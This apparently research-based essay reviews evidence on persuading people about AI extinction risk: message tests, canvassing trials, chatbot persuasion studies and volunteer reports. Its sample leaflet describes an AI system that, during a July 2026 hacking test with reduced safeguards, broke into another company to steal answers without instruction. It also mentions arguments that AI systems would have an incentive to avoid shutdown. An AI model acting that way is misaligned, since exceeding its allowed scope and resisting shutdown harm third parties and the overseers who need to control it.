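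People can worry about losing their jobs to AI without acting on that worry. They tend to mention jobs first when asked about harms from AI, but jobs scored well below environmental damage in the British trial. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw job losses as a political problem, which may explain the lower score.

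The main disagreement is about what happens after people join. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that it might produce only age limits on chatbots. That possibility matters more for PauseAI than for most groups, because even the full list of reforms falls short of a halt.

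A PauseAI staff member started out agreeing with this approach and changed their mind after about a year. The idea was that people who joined over some other worry would come to care about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The staff member concluded that PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does and use current events as occasions to talk about it. At a protest over Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments, for example, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

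PauseAI recruited hardly anyone this way, so its experience, though useful, doesn't show that people recruited on other issues fail to become concerned about extinction. PauseAI also didn't send the same artists a message about extinction, which might have recruited just as few.

PauseAI's flyering guide takes a middle position. Under its "Yes And" rule, borrowed from improvised comedy, volunteers should tell people whose worries seem too mild or misdirected that "they are more right than they know" instead of correcting them. If a student is afraid that AI will take her first job, a volunteer might agree and add that the same companies hope to automate nearly all work, including the work of keeping AI under control. This lets the volunteer move from the student's concern to the argument about extinction without pretending that jobs are the group's main cause.

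Engagious recommends a similar order for scripts, starting with current problems and then moving to the Hugging Face incident, catastrophic risks and finally regulation. But it chose this starting point before the research began and didn't compare it with starting from extinction.

I would open a leaflet with the incident in which a company lost control of its AI, because it is concrete, recent and about the right subject, and mention extinction a few lines later. The message tests give some reason not to put extinction first, but a group that recruits only people worried about water bills will struggle to campaign for a halt. The tests also report averages, which matter less for recruiting. The leaflet needs to include the word "extinction" so that readers who would come to a meeting about it can find it.

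### Objections to answer

In 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 31 per cent of the sample disagreed with it, and researchers grouped their reasons into themes. The last column gives my suggestions, which nobody has tested.

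| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What a leaflet could do |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Avoid ranking AI against them |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | Explain how it could |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Describe something that has already happened |
| People will stay in control | 9% | Show a case where they didn't |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | Make clear that the demand is about the most powerful systems |
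| AI isn't capable of harm | 5% | Describe what AI agents can now do |
| It's science fiction | 3% | Keep the language plain |

Many people objected to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, though some of those who objected may still have supported action on AI. The objection that AI isn't a threat yet has probably weakened since 2023, when one respondent pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message.

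### An example leaflet

The leaflet below is about 160 words long and takes about 40 seconds to read. Most people will spend less time on it, so the headline and the invitation should be in the largest type.

| Leaflet text | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| **AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company.** | A real incident seemed to persuade people in the Engagious groups when executives' warnings hadn't. The line makes sense to someone who reads nothing else. |
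| In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI could hack. It had reduced some safeguards for the test, but nobody told the AI to attack a real company. It broke into one called Hugging Face anyway, to steal the answers. | This follows OpenAI's account. It mentions the reduced safeguards because a reader who found out about them later might distrust everything else. It also answers people who think AI only does what it is told. |
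| OpenAI called this a "warning shot". | The company is describing its own failure, which is harder to dismiss as marketing than a prediction. Nobody has tested this line on conservatives. |
| AI companies are racing to build systems far more capable than people. Nobody knows how to control such a system. If it pursued goals we never chose, it could kill everyone. | Extinction appears in plain words, with a reason. There is no "5 per cent", which might reassure some readers, and no comparison with nuclear war. |
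| Couldn't we just switch it off? Only if we noticed in time. In July, OpenAI took days to find out. | The leaflet raises one common objection and answers it at once, because unanswered counterarguments seemed to reverse the effect in the AI Impacts survey. |
| If you worry more about jobs or children, you're right to worry. The same race is driving those problems too. | This is PauseAI's "Yes And" in print, using the two themes that did best in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. |
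| We want the US, China and other countries to agree to stop the race until someone shows how to make AI safe. | A remedy gives readers some hope. Naming China matters because some conservative men in the dial tests feared that the US would restrain only itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. |
| **Come and talk about it: Tuesday, 7 pm, City Library, Room 2.** | One specific request suits the reader who is already worried, who is also the one most likely to come. |

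## What trials of canvassing found

Political scientists have run dozens of randomised trials of canvassing, though apparently none on extinction risk from AI. Short appeals for a candidate in the weeks before an American general election changed almost nobody's vote. Deep canvassing, which uses longer conversations that include personal stories, reduced prejudice against immigrants and transgender people by small amounts, and the change lasted for weeks or months. A volunteer could hand out several leaflets in the time one such conversation takes, so the conversation has to influence one person much more than a leaflet does to be as good a use of time.

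### Ordinary canvassing in American elections

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman did much of this research. Their 2017 paper, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (final journal version 2018), combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. The average effect in general elections was zero, but the results of the 40 experiments varied with the kind of election and the timing.

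| When campaigns contacted voters | Average effect in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last two months before a general election | +0.13 | −0.29 to +0.55 |
| Earlier, with a survey straight afterwards | +2.13 | −0.20 to +4.45 |
| Earlier, with a survey later on | −0.59 | −2.52 to +1.35 |
| Before a primary election | +4.51 | −1.40 to +10.42 |
| Before a vote on a ballot measure | +3.23 | +1.44 to +5.03 |

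*A positive figure means that contact won support for the side that made it.*

Close to a general election, contact persuades about one voter in 800 on the best guess and one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Excluding one study that disagreed with the rest raises the estimated immediate effect of early contact to 3.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval no longer includes zero. Only two studies provide evidence that such effects fade.

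Few of the 40 experiments tested conversations. Eight tested them within two months of an election, and their average effect was −2 points, give or take about 3, too imprecise to be much use. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that canvasses across the US. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

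Working America's canvassers used a typical campaign script. They asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, said their organisation was independent of any party, and then explained the candidates' records on that issue. The script failed even though it addressed each voter's own concerns.

Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a campaign, voters have already heard all the information they want to remember, and otherwise rely on the party label on the ballot. The result for ballot measures supports this, because ballot measures have no party label. An AI group might find that result encouraging, but 12 of the 23 estimates behind it come from mailings rather than conversations.

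Working America did better when it ran large experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). A volunteer group could not afford experiments on that scale.

### Five million doors in France

A French campaign got a very different result. In 2012, about 80,000 activists knocked on five million doors for François Hollande, the Socialist candidate for president, according to Quartz's *Can you change someone's politics by talking to them for five minutes?* Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, randomly chose which precincts the activists would visit, then compared the official results. The trial covered 4,674 precincts and 5.02 million voters, according to J-PAL's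 *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*.

The visits had no effect on turnout. They raised Hollande's share of the vote in the first round and accounted for a quarter of his winning margin of about 1.1 million votes in the second. That quarter is roughly 285,000 votes, or one for every 18 doors. The effect persisted in later elections.

Pons was the campaign's field director and had an interest in the outcome, but the use of official vote counts left little room for bias in measuring it. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Pons said that the conversations generally lasted three to five minutes and that people were surprised to find a canvasser at the door, since the practice was fairly new in France. The visits seem to have won over undecided people who would have voted anyway.

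Novelty alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because most voters in Working America's competitive elections had received no other persuasive visit either. A more plausible explanation is that the French campaign reached more undecided people, though nobody has tested this directly.

### Inside a deep canvassing conversation

Deep canvassing aims at people who *have* made up their minds. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe conversations about unauthorised immigrants that went roughly like this:

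1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter by name and asks her to rate a policy, such as legal status for people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children.
2. He asks what she sees on each side of the issue. If she says something hostile about immigrants, he shows interest in her reasons and does not criticise her.
3. He tells her about an immigrant he knows or, if he is an immigrant, about himself.
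4. He asks about her own experience with immigrants, then about a time when someone showed her compassion and she really needed it.
5. He asks what her story might mean for how people treat immigrants, so that she makes the connection herself.
6. He corrects common misconceptions and explains why he supports the policy.
7. He asks where she stands now, and whether and why the conversation changed her view.

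A typical conversation took 11 minutes. About 70 per cent of the people canvassers reached stayed to the end, and 77 per cent told a story of their own.

The second rating is part of the persuasion. Kalla and Broockman expected a change of mind to last longer if the voter said it aloud, although they did not test this. The rating would be nearly worthless as a measurement because of social desirability bias, so they relied on separate surveys.

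The method rests on the idea that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting that they were wrong, and giving in to a stranger can make them feel manipulated. Arguments are also easy to answer. If the canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the other person can reply that immigrants will still compete for jobs. People find it harder to argue with a story about someone's life, and harder to feel attacked by a canvasser who has asked for their opinion and listened to it.

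Canvassers spent about six weeks trying out versions of the script. They dropped a question about a time the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because it seemed to produce less understanding of what immigrants go through.

### A study that Science retracted

The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method while campaigning for same-sex marriage. In 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in the journal Science that a short conversation with the center's canvassers could change people's views on the subject for a long time. Gay rights advocates around the world used the article as a template.

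Broockman and Kalla found irregularities in the article's data while running a follow-up study of the LA LGBT Center's canvassing, according to *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016). *Science* retracted the article on 28 May 2015. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) says that LaCour admitted falsifying some details of the study, including some about how the data were collected. PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice study says* reports that LaCour denied the claims against him but said he had no proof, because the original data no longer existed.

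The retraction left no evidence that deep canvassing worked, but it did not show that the method failed. Broockman and Kalla's own trial, published in Science in April 2016, was the first credible test.

### The Miami trial

Miami-Dade County passed an ordinance in December 2014 to protect transgender people from discrimination. The Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a local LGBT organisation, feared a backlash and sent canvassers to talk to voters.

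Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 registered voters by post to take an online survey that seemed to have nothing to do with canvassing, and 1,825 took it. They randomly assigned 913 of these people to a conversation about transgender people and 912 to a placebo conversation about recycling, keeping members of the same household in the same group. In June 2015, 56 canvassers visited them and reached 501.

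The canvassers explained that voters might have to decide whether to repeal the ordinance, asked for their opinions and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how that was similar to what transgender people experience. This took about ten minutes.

The people canvassers had reached received surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. Each survey included dozens of unrelated questions to hide its purpose. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them than the recycling group did. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups was still there after three months, when 385 people answered. It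 appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, and whether or not the canvasser was transgender.

The effect averaged 0.16 standard deviations among everyone who came to the door and 0.22 among those who went on to give their first opinion.

The results for the ordinance were less clear. The two groups supported it equally after three days and three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender". They recorded this suspicion in advance and added a definition to the six-week survey. With the definition, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap was 0.40 points just after everyone watched an attack advertisement, and 0.30 points at three months. Those last two differences were statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which tests for an effect only in the expected direction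 and is easier to pass.

Fewer than 3 per cent of the invited voters took the first survey, so the participants were unusually willing to answer a stranger's questions. Other people might respond less to a canvasser, though this doesn't make the comparison between the groups unfair. Both first-time and experienced canvassers were effective, which is encouraging for a small chapter.

### Why talking about recycling saves money

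Most people don't answer the door. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) shows how expensive this makes a trial without a placebo conversation. Suppose a conversation raises support for a policy by 5 percentage points, but canvassers reach only 20 per cent of the people on their list. A fair comparison includes the people who never had the conversation, so the difference shrinks to 1 point.

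Detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people, or 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200. At $5 for each response and $3 for each attempted visit to the half of participants assigned to be canvassed, the trial would cost $520,000.

A placebo conversation lets researchers identify who in the comparison group answers the door. Canvassers visit both groups and open in the same way, so the people who answer should be similar, and the researchers can ignore everyone else. At the same prices, knocking on 16,000 doors to reach 3,200 people would cost $48,000 and surveys would cost $16,000. The total of $64,000 is about an eighth of the original cost. In Miami, where canvassers reached 27 per cent of the people on their list, a trial without the placebo conversation about recycling would have needed about 6,600 people instead of 1,825 to be as precise.

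These figures hold only if everyone answers the survey. Fewer than 10 per cent of people in the US answer telephone surveys, which raises the cost again. Broockman and colleagues therefore combine the placebo with three other practices: they survey people online, question them once before canvassers visit, and merge several questions into a single score. They estimate that the four practices together cut the cost of a typical canvassing trial from over $1 million to about $20,000.

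### Which part of the conversation matters

The Miami conversation combined many elements, so its success did not show which of them mattered. Kalla and Broockman later varied the elements in three trials that reached 6,869 voters in seven places.

| Trial and type of conversation | Average length | Effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who gave a first opinion | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
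| Miami, 2015: stories and video | about 10 min | 0.16 SD | 0.22 SD | 3 months |
| Immigration, 2018: stories and arguments | 11 min | 0.08 SD | 0.12 SD | 3–6 months |
| Immigration, 2018: arguments only | 5 min | 0.02 SD (could be chance) | 0.03 SD | 3–6 months |
| Transgender people, 2016: stories and video | 10.5 min | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 1 month |
| Transgender people, 2016: video only | 7.7 min | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 1 month |
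| Transgender people, 2016: stories by phone | 6.6 min | 0.04 SD | 0.08 SD | 1 month |

*Effects are averages over all the follow-up surveys, compared with a placebo conversation.*

The immigration trial is the most informative because it randomized whether canvassers exchanged stories with a voter or only corrected misconceptions and gave arguments. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers exchanged stories, the effect lasted until the final survey, about four and a half months later on average, even though immigration was a major issue in that autumn's elections.

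An effect of 0.08 SD is small. On average, people who had the full conversation strongly supported 33 per cent of the pro-immigration policies in the survey, compared with 29 per cent in the placebo group. The share of policies they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. So the conversations may have strengthened existing support more than they won over opponents.

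The version with stories was also twice as long, and the extra time might explain the difference in results. The 2016 trial gives some evidence against this, because its shorter conversation worked about as well as its longer one, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference between them. The shorter conversation didn't require anyone to tell a personal story. Voters watched a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilets, and then discussed it with the canvasser.

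*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports three more field studies and a survey experiment. These tested whether hearing a story about someone in the group would reduce prejudice if canvassers didn't also ask voters to recall a similar experience of their own and talk about someone they knew in the group. Hearing the story was enough to reduce prejudice durably, and leaving out both requests did not weaken the effect.

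It is less clear why hearing a story works. Kalla and Broockman found that it also changed several things that might themselves reduce prejudice. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) uses their study to examine whether such changes can show why a treatment works. A story could increase empathy and reduce prejudice separately, without the empathy causing the drop in prejudice.

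*Listen for a change?*, a 2025 trial, tested whether listening well makes canvassers more persuasive. Professional canvassers held ten-minute video conversations with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. AlphaGalileo's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* gives the exact topic as in-state tuition, the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. The trial randomised whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judging. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and these effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but it did not make them more likely to change their minds.

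The trial suggests that listening won't persuade anyone on its own, but listening may still help on the street. The participants had already agreed to a video call, while a passer-by can walk off at any moment, and someone who feels that a volunteer is listening may stay long enough to hear the story.

### Abortion and criminal sentencing

There is less evidence on other subjects. Broockman and colleagues used all four of their cost-saving practices to test a door-to-door canvass about abortion, and got a precise estimate of no effect. The same team had just found a large effect in Miami, so the abortion result is a reason not to assume that careful canvassing works on every subject.

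The ballot-measure experiments on criminal justice include canvassing about California's three-strikes law, which imposes long sentences on repeat offenders. Two versions of the message gained an estimated 13 and 24 points, but both intervals included zero and each was more than 50 points wide. A mailing about a different sentencing measure gave a more believable estimate of 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.1. None of these campaigns used deep canvassing.

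Canvassing may also change the people who do it. In *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*, Kalla and Broockman studied three campaigns in which activists talked with voters who disagreed with them. They argue that hearing those voters' perspectives can make activists less hostile to the other party, which would help an AI group that wants to work with lawmakers from both parties.

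### Chatbots as canvassers

Researchers have recently begun to test deep canvassing by chatbot. A chatbot costs far less than a team of canvassers and can follow the same instructions with everyone. Because it has no face, voice or personal experiences to share, any effect it has must come from something else.

In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to chat with an AI about immigration or, as a placebo, about smartphones. Immediately afterwards, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations (SD) lower in the immigration group than in the placebo group, and support for pro-immigration policies was 0.14 SD higher. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

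The transcripts again suggest that stories help persuade people. People's views changed most when the chatbot asked about their experience of immigration, they said they had none, and it then told them about a particular immigrant. Exchanges of information did not predict any change. But people were not randomly assigned to these exchanges, and those who cooperate with a chatbot's questions may be easier to persuade anyway.

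In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues compared several kinds of chatbot conversation among 554 people in the UK. They asked about attitudes before and after the conversations, with a chat about everyday life as the control.

| Chatbot conversation | Change in support for refugees | Change in support for policies |
|---|---|---|
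| Taking the role of a refugee | +9.7 points | +5.7 points |
| Imagining refugees' lives | +3.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Interview about the person's own views | +2.9 points | +1.0 point (could be chance) |
| Correcting false beliefs | +1.1 points (could be chance) | +1.3 points (could be chance) |

Role-play also raised support the most among 250 people in Kenya, by 12.6 points. Correcting false beliefs raised support there by 6.9 points, so facts can sometimes change opinions on this subject.

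These large figures need some caution because participants answered the same questions just before and just after the chat, and may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. When Bashardoust and colleagues compared the chats with a flyer of arguments, support for refugees was still 7.5 points higher after role-play than after the flyer, but the interview and the exercise in imagining refugees' lives were not clearly more effective than the flyer. In a third experiment, again with 554 people in the UK, the effect after two weeks was weaker and could have been due to chance.

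People also say much less in text chats than in conversations at the door. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an immigration experiment with 5,198 people in which the median participant typed fewer than 100 words.

### When facts persuade

Facts do better on ordinary policy questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with someone who argued for it, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

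Members of the public with no preparation raised agreement by 4.7 points. The best performers from a persuasion tournament raised it by 7.2 points, and elite competitive debaters who did about eight hours of paid research raised it by 8.3. AI systems instructed to provide information did better than all three groups, beating the unprepared public by 8.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

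The most relevant result for volunteers is that ordinary people, without preparation, changed strangers' minds about policy by arguing with them, though the election trials might suggest this is impossible. But the participants were taking part in a study and gave their second rating immediately, before the effect could fade.

### From prejudice to a forecast

Most of the lasting effects are changes in how people feel about a group, such as immigrants or transgender people. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) extends this to feelings about supporters of the other party, with a chatbot playing one of them. Stories are well suited to changing such feelings. If a voter dislikes immigrants partly because she has never heard what their lives are like, hearing about one immigrant's life gives her a relevant reason to reconsider.

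Whether AI will cause human extinction is a different kind of question, because listeners can learn very little about how probable extinction is from a moving story about one person. A volunteer's account of how she came to worry about AI may show the listener that a sensible person can hold this view, but it isn't evidence that the view is right. The canvassers were also trying to make a group of people seem less threatening, whereas AI volunteers want listeners to take a threat more seriously, and none of these trials shows that exchanging stories can do that.

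In the refugee experiments, people became more willing to support refugees, but their general perceptions of refugees, including how threatening refugees seemed, did not measurably change. If AI conversations worked the same way, a listener might become more willing to sign a petition without thinking extinction any more likely, which would help a group that wants signatures but not one that wants to change beliefs.

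Volunteers may also face less of the resistance that deep canvassing is meant to overcome, since few passers-by have a stake in believing that AI is safe and the subject does not yet divide voters as clearly as immigration does. In this respect, extinction risk resembles a ballot measure, on which people often have no settled view and plain information can still persuade them. Clear arguments may therefore work better for AI than they did for immigration, though that advantage will probably shrink if the parties take firm opposing sides.

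Volunteers at a table would find it hard to notice even an effect as large as those in the later deep canvassing trials. If worry about AI has a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is a rise of 0.2 points. The deep canvassing trials also measured attitudes in surveys, not whether anyone wrote to a representative or came to a meeting. Among people who already think AI is likely to cause extinction, very few treat it as a top political issue, so an AI group could shift attitudes as much as those trials did without recruiting anyone.

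## Talking with people about AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of face-to-face conversations about extinction risk from AI. The closest design is in *DeliberationBench* (2026), which had people talk with a chatbot about either travel or policy questions, half of them on AI, but did not test conversations about extinction. The other evidence is a survey at a lecture, a set of interviews with AI researchers, a long argument among forecasters and reports from volunteers. None of these had a comparison group, so they can't measure the effect of a conversation.

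### A lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who had collected counterarguments from colleagues. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

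*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared an audience's answers to an anonymous survey before and after a public event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject.

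| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

*One more person had heard nothing at all.*

The 12-point rise is a rough figure because people chose from seven ranges, and one step in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points. The average would rise that much if nine of the 15 near-newcomers each moved up one such step. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

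The audience was also very unusual. People who chose to spend an evening at a talk on AI extinction risk started with an average estimate of 50 per cent, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. If some of the forty left because the talk didn't convince them, the measured average rise is too high. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had known beforehand only at the end, when someone who had just learned a lot might rate their earlier knowledge lower. That alone could make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

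Opinion moved slightly the other way at an event where both sides spoke. In June 2023, two AI researchers argued before a Canadian audience that AI poses an existential threat, and two argued that it doesn't. About 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against it. A swing that small may mean nothing, but someone who talks to a volunteer can hear the other side from a friend the same evening, so the Harvard figures are probably close to the most a conversation can achieve.

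### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, before founding Humans in Control, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented and discussed two arguments for worrying about advanced AI. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

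Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said that it had led them to do something new in their work. Missing answers can't explain much of these results, because about 43 per cent of the original 97 would still have reported a lasting effect even if the interview had none on the 15 who weren't emailed or didn't reply.

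The follow-up has an advantage over the Harvard survey because it took place months after the interviews and before the release of ChatGPT put AI all over the news. But the researchers were answering the person who had interviewed them, which invites social desirability bias. The question also covered changes of belief in either direction, so a researcher who became more sceptical could truthfully have said yes. An hour-long interview with someone who knows the field well is also very different from a five-minute conversation at a table.

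Some of the details are still useful to volunteers. Whether a researcher found the arguments valid during the interview did not predict whether the interview had a lasting effect, so a lukewarm listener may still be influenced. None of the people who took a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on the problem. Gates found that people who said they had changed their minds during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect later, and suggests asking people whether they have changed their minds, though some people may just be more inclined to say yes to both questions.

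### Eight weeks of argument

Long discussions can also leave people's views almost unchanged. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

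At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant put it at 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Half of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of growing attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so at least some of the change was not due to the sceptics' arguments.

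The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and both expected AI to surpass people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. They differed over what usually happens in the world, with the sceptics starting from the observation that the world tends to change slowly and the worried group from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

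Experts who argue with each other in adversarial collaborations often keep their original views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said no one's had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

People who stop at a table should be easier to persuade than these sceptics, because they weren't picked for strong disagreement and most have never worked out a forecast. The study is a better guide to talking with a determined opponent who wants a long argument. It also gives volunteers a reason not to argue over the exact probability. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high".

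### What volunteers heard in 2026

The most optimistic field report comes from a volunteer for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had passed an AI safety bill and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, including around five shifts for Bores in the previous month. About 90 per cent of the voters he spoke to had a full conversation with him about AI, which had never happened to him with any other issue.

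By his own judgement, he had 4 to 8 persuasive conversations an hour. He counted a conversation as persuasive if he thought it had made the voter at least 15 per cent more likely to choose Bores, and if the voter took a leaflet or left a name and postcode. If he meant percentage points, that comes to at least 0.6 to 1.2 votes an hour. Tom Smith, who also volunteered for Bores, asked canvassers how many people they had persuaded and got an answer close to one an hour. He reduced this to a third of a vote an hour for good canvassers and a tenth for weaker ones, to allow for optimistic reports, polite voters and people who would have chosen Bores anyway. Smith's figures are also guesses, but anyone keeping a personal tally would be wise to apply a similar discount.

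Many of these votes had little to do with extinction. In his most efficient conversation, which took about thirty seconds, one canvasser told voters that one of Donald Trump's biggest donors was paying for attacks on Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores lost the primary in June. He might have lost by more without the conversations, so the loss doesn't show that they failed.

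Another volunteer, with help from two friends, interviewed 101 people in New York and New Jersey, aiming to ask questions rather than persuade. About half the interviews took place at people's doors and the rest in parks and on the street. Around ten were in Spanish. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, only 2 wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible.

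That figure may be unreliable, because the interviewer often read out only the two or three options closest to what the person had already said. The interviewer's notes on misunderstandings are more reliable, and any volunteer can use them. Some people who hated AI said they would be less likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI", apparently because they remembered the end of the phrase and forgot the word "limits". A few had never heard of AI, and understood best when the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars. Others refused to consider hypothetical questions, and one compared asking whether anyone should develop superhuman AI to asking whether the grass should be pink.

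In a third account, someone travelled from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train, interviewing people along the way. Hardly anyone the cyclist met knew what the latest AI systems could do, but nearly everyone was worried or became so after thinking about the next ten years. The cyclist concluded that volunteers should inform people rather than argue with them.

When the cyclist asked whether AI might soon go rogue and kill everyone, people tended to say it sounded possible, but without much emotion. They reacted far more strongly to a future in which machines did all the work and people had enough to live on but were no longer needed. The cyclist's questions led people step by step toward concern, and someone who has just agreed that AI will soon surpass humans can hardly say that this is nothing to worry about. But the flat reaction to extinction is believable, since the questions encouraged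 a stronger one. It also matches the polls in which many people call extinction likely and few treat AI as a priority.

### What voters mean by losing control

The Bores volunteer wrote that voters were surprisingly open to talking about existential risk, but readers of his account disagreed about what those voters had accepted. One critic argued that most people who dislike AI dislike what companies, governments and employers do with it. Because ordinary people have no say over those uses, the critic said, they may take "losing control of AI" to mean that powerful people will misuse it. The critic compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers may only mean that people keep believing in UFOs.

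The volunteer replied that he had never claimed to agree with voters on the odds of extinction. He was surprised that he could say "we could lose control over it" to a stranger at all. A year earlier, he would have expected to hear that AI was a bubble or just predicted words. He thought that to form a political alliance, people only had to find out that they wanted the same thing, even if they disagreed about the odds.

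This is a good answer for someone seeking votes but a worse one for a group seeking a halt, because a voter who fears corporate misuse might be satisfied with fines and audits. The volunteer thought a full stop would cause a recession, so he expected a serious campaign for one to divide people worried about jobs from people worried about extinction.

The critic is also right to worry about the word. In the New York and New Jersey interviews, at least one person took "controls on developing more powerful AI" to mean that politicians would get control of the AIs. A volunteer can clear this up by asking, "Do you mean the companies doing something bad with it, or the AI doing something nobody wanted?" She should not count a worry about what companies will do with AI as agreement that the AI itself might do something nobody wanted.

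### A sample conversation

The following conversation is invented. It adapts the steps that deep canvassers used when they talked about immigration.

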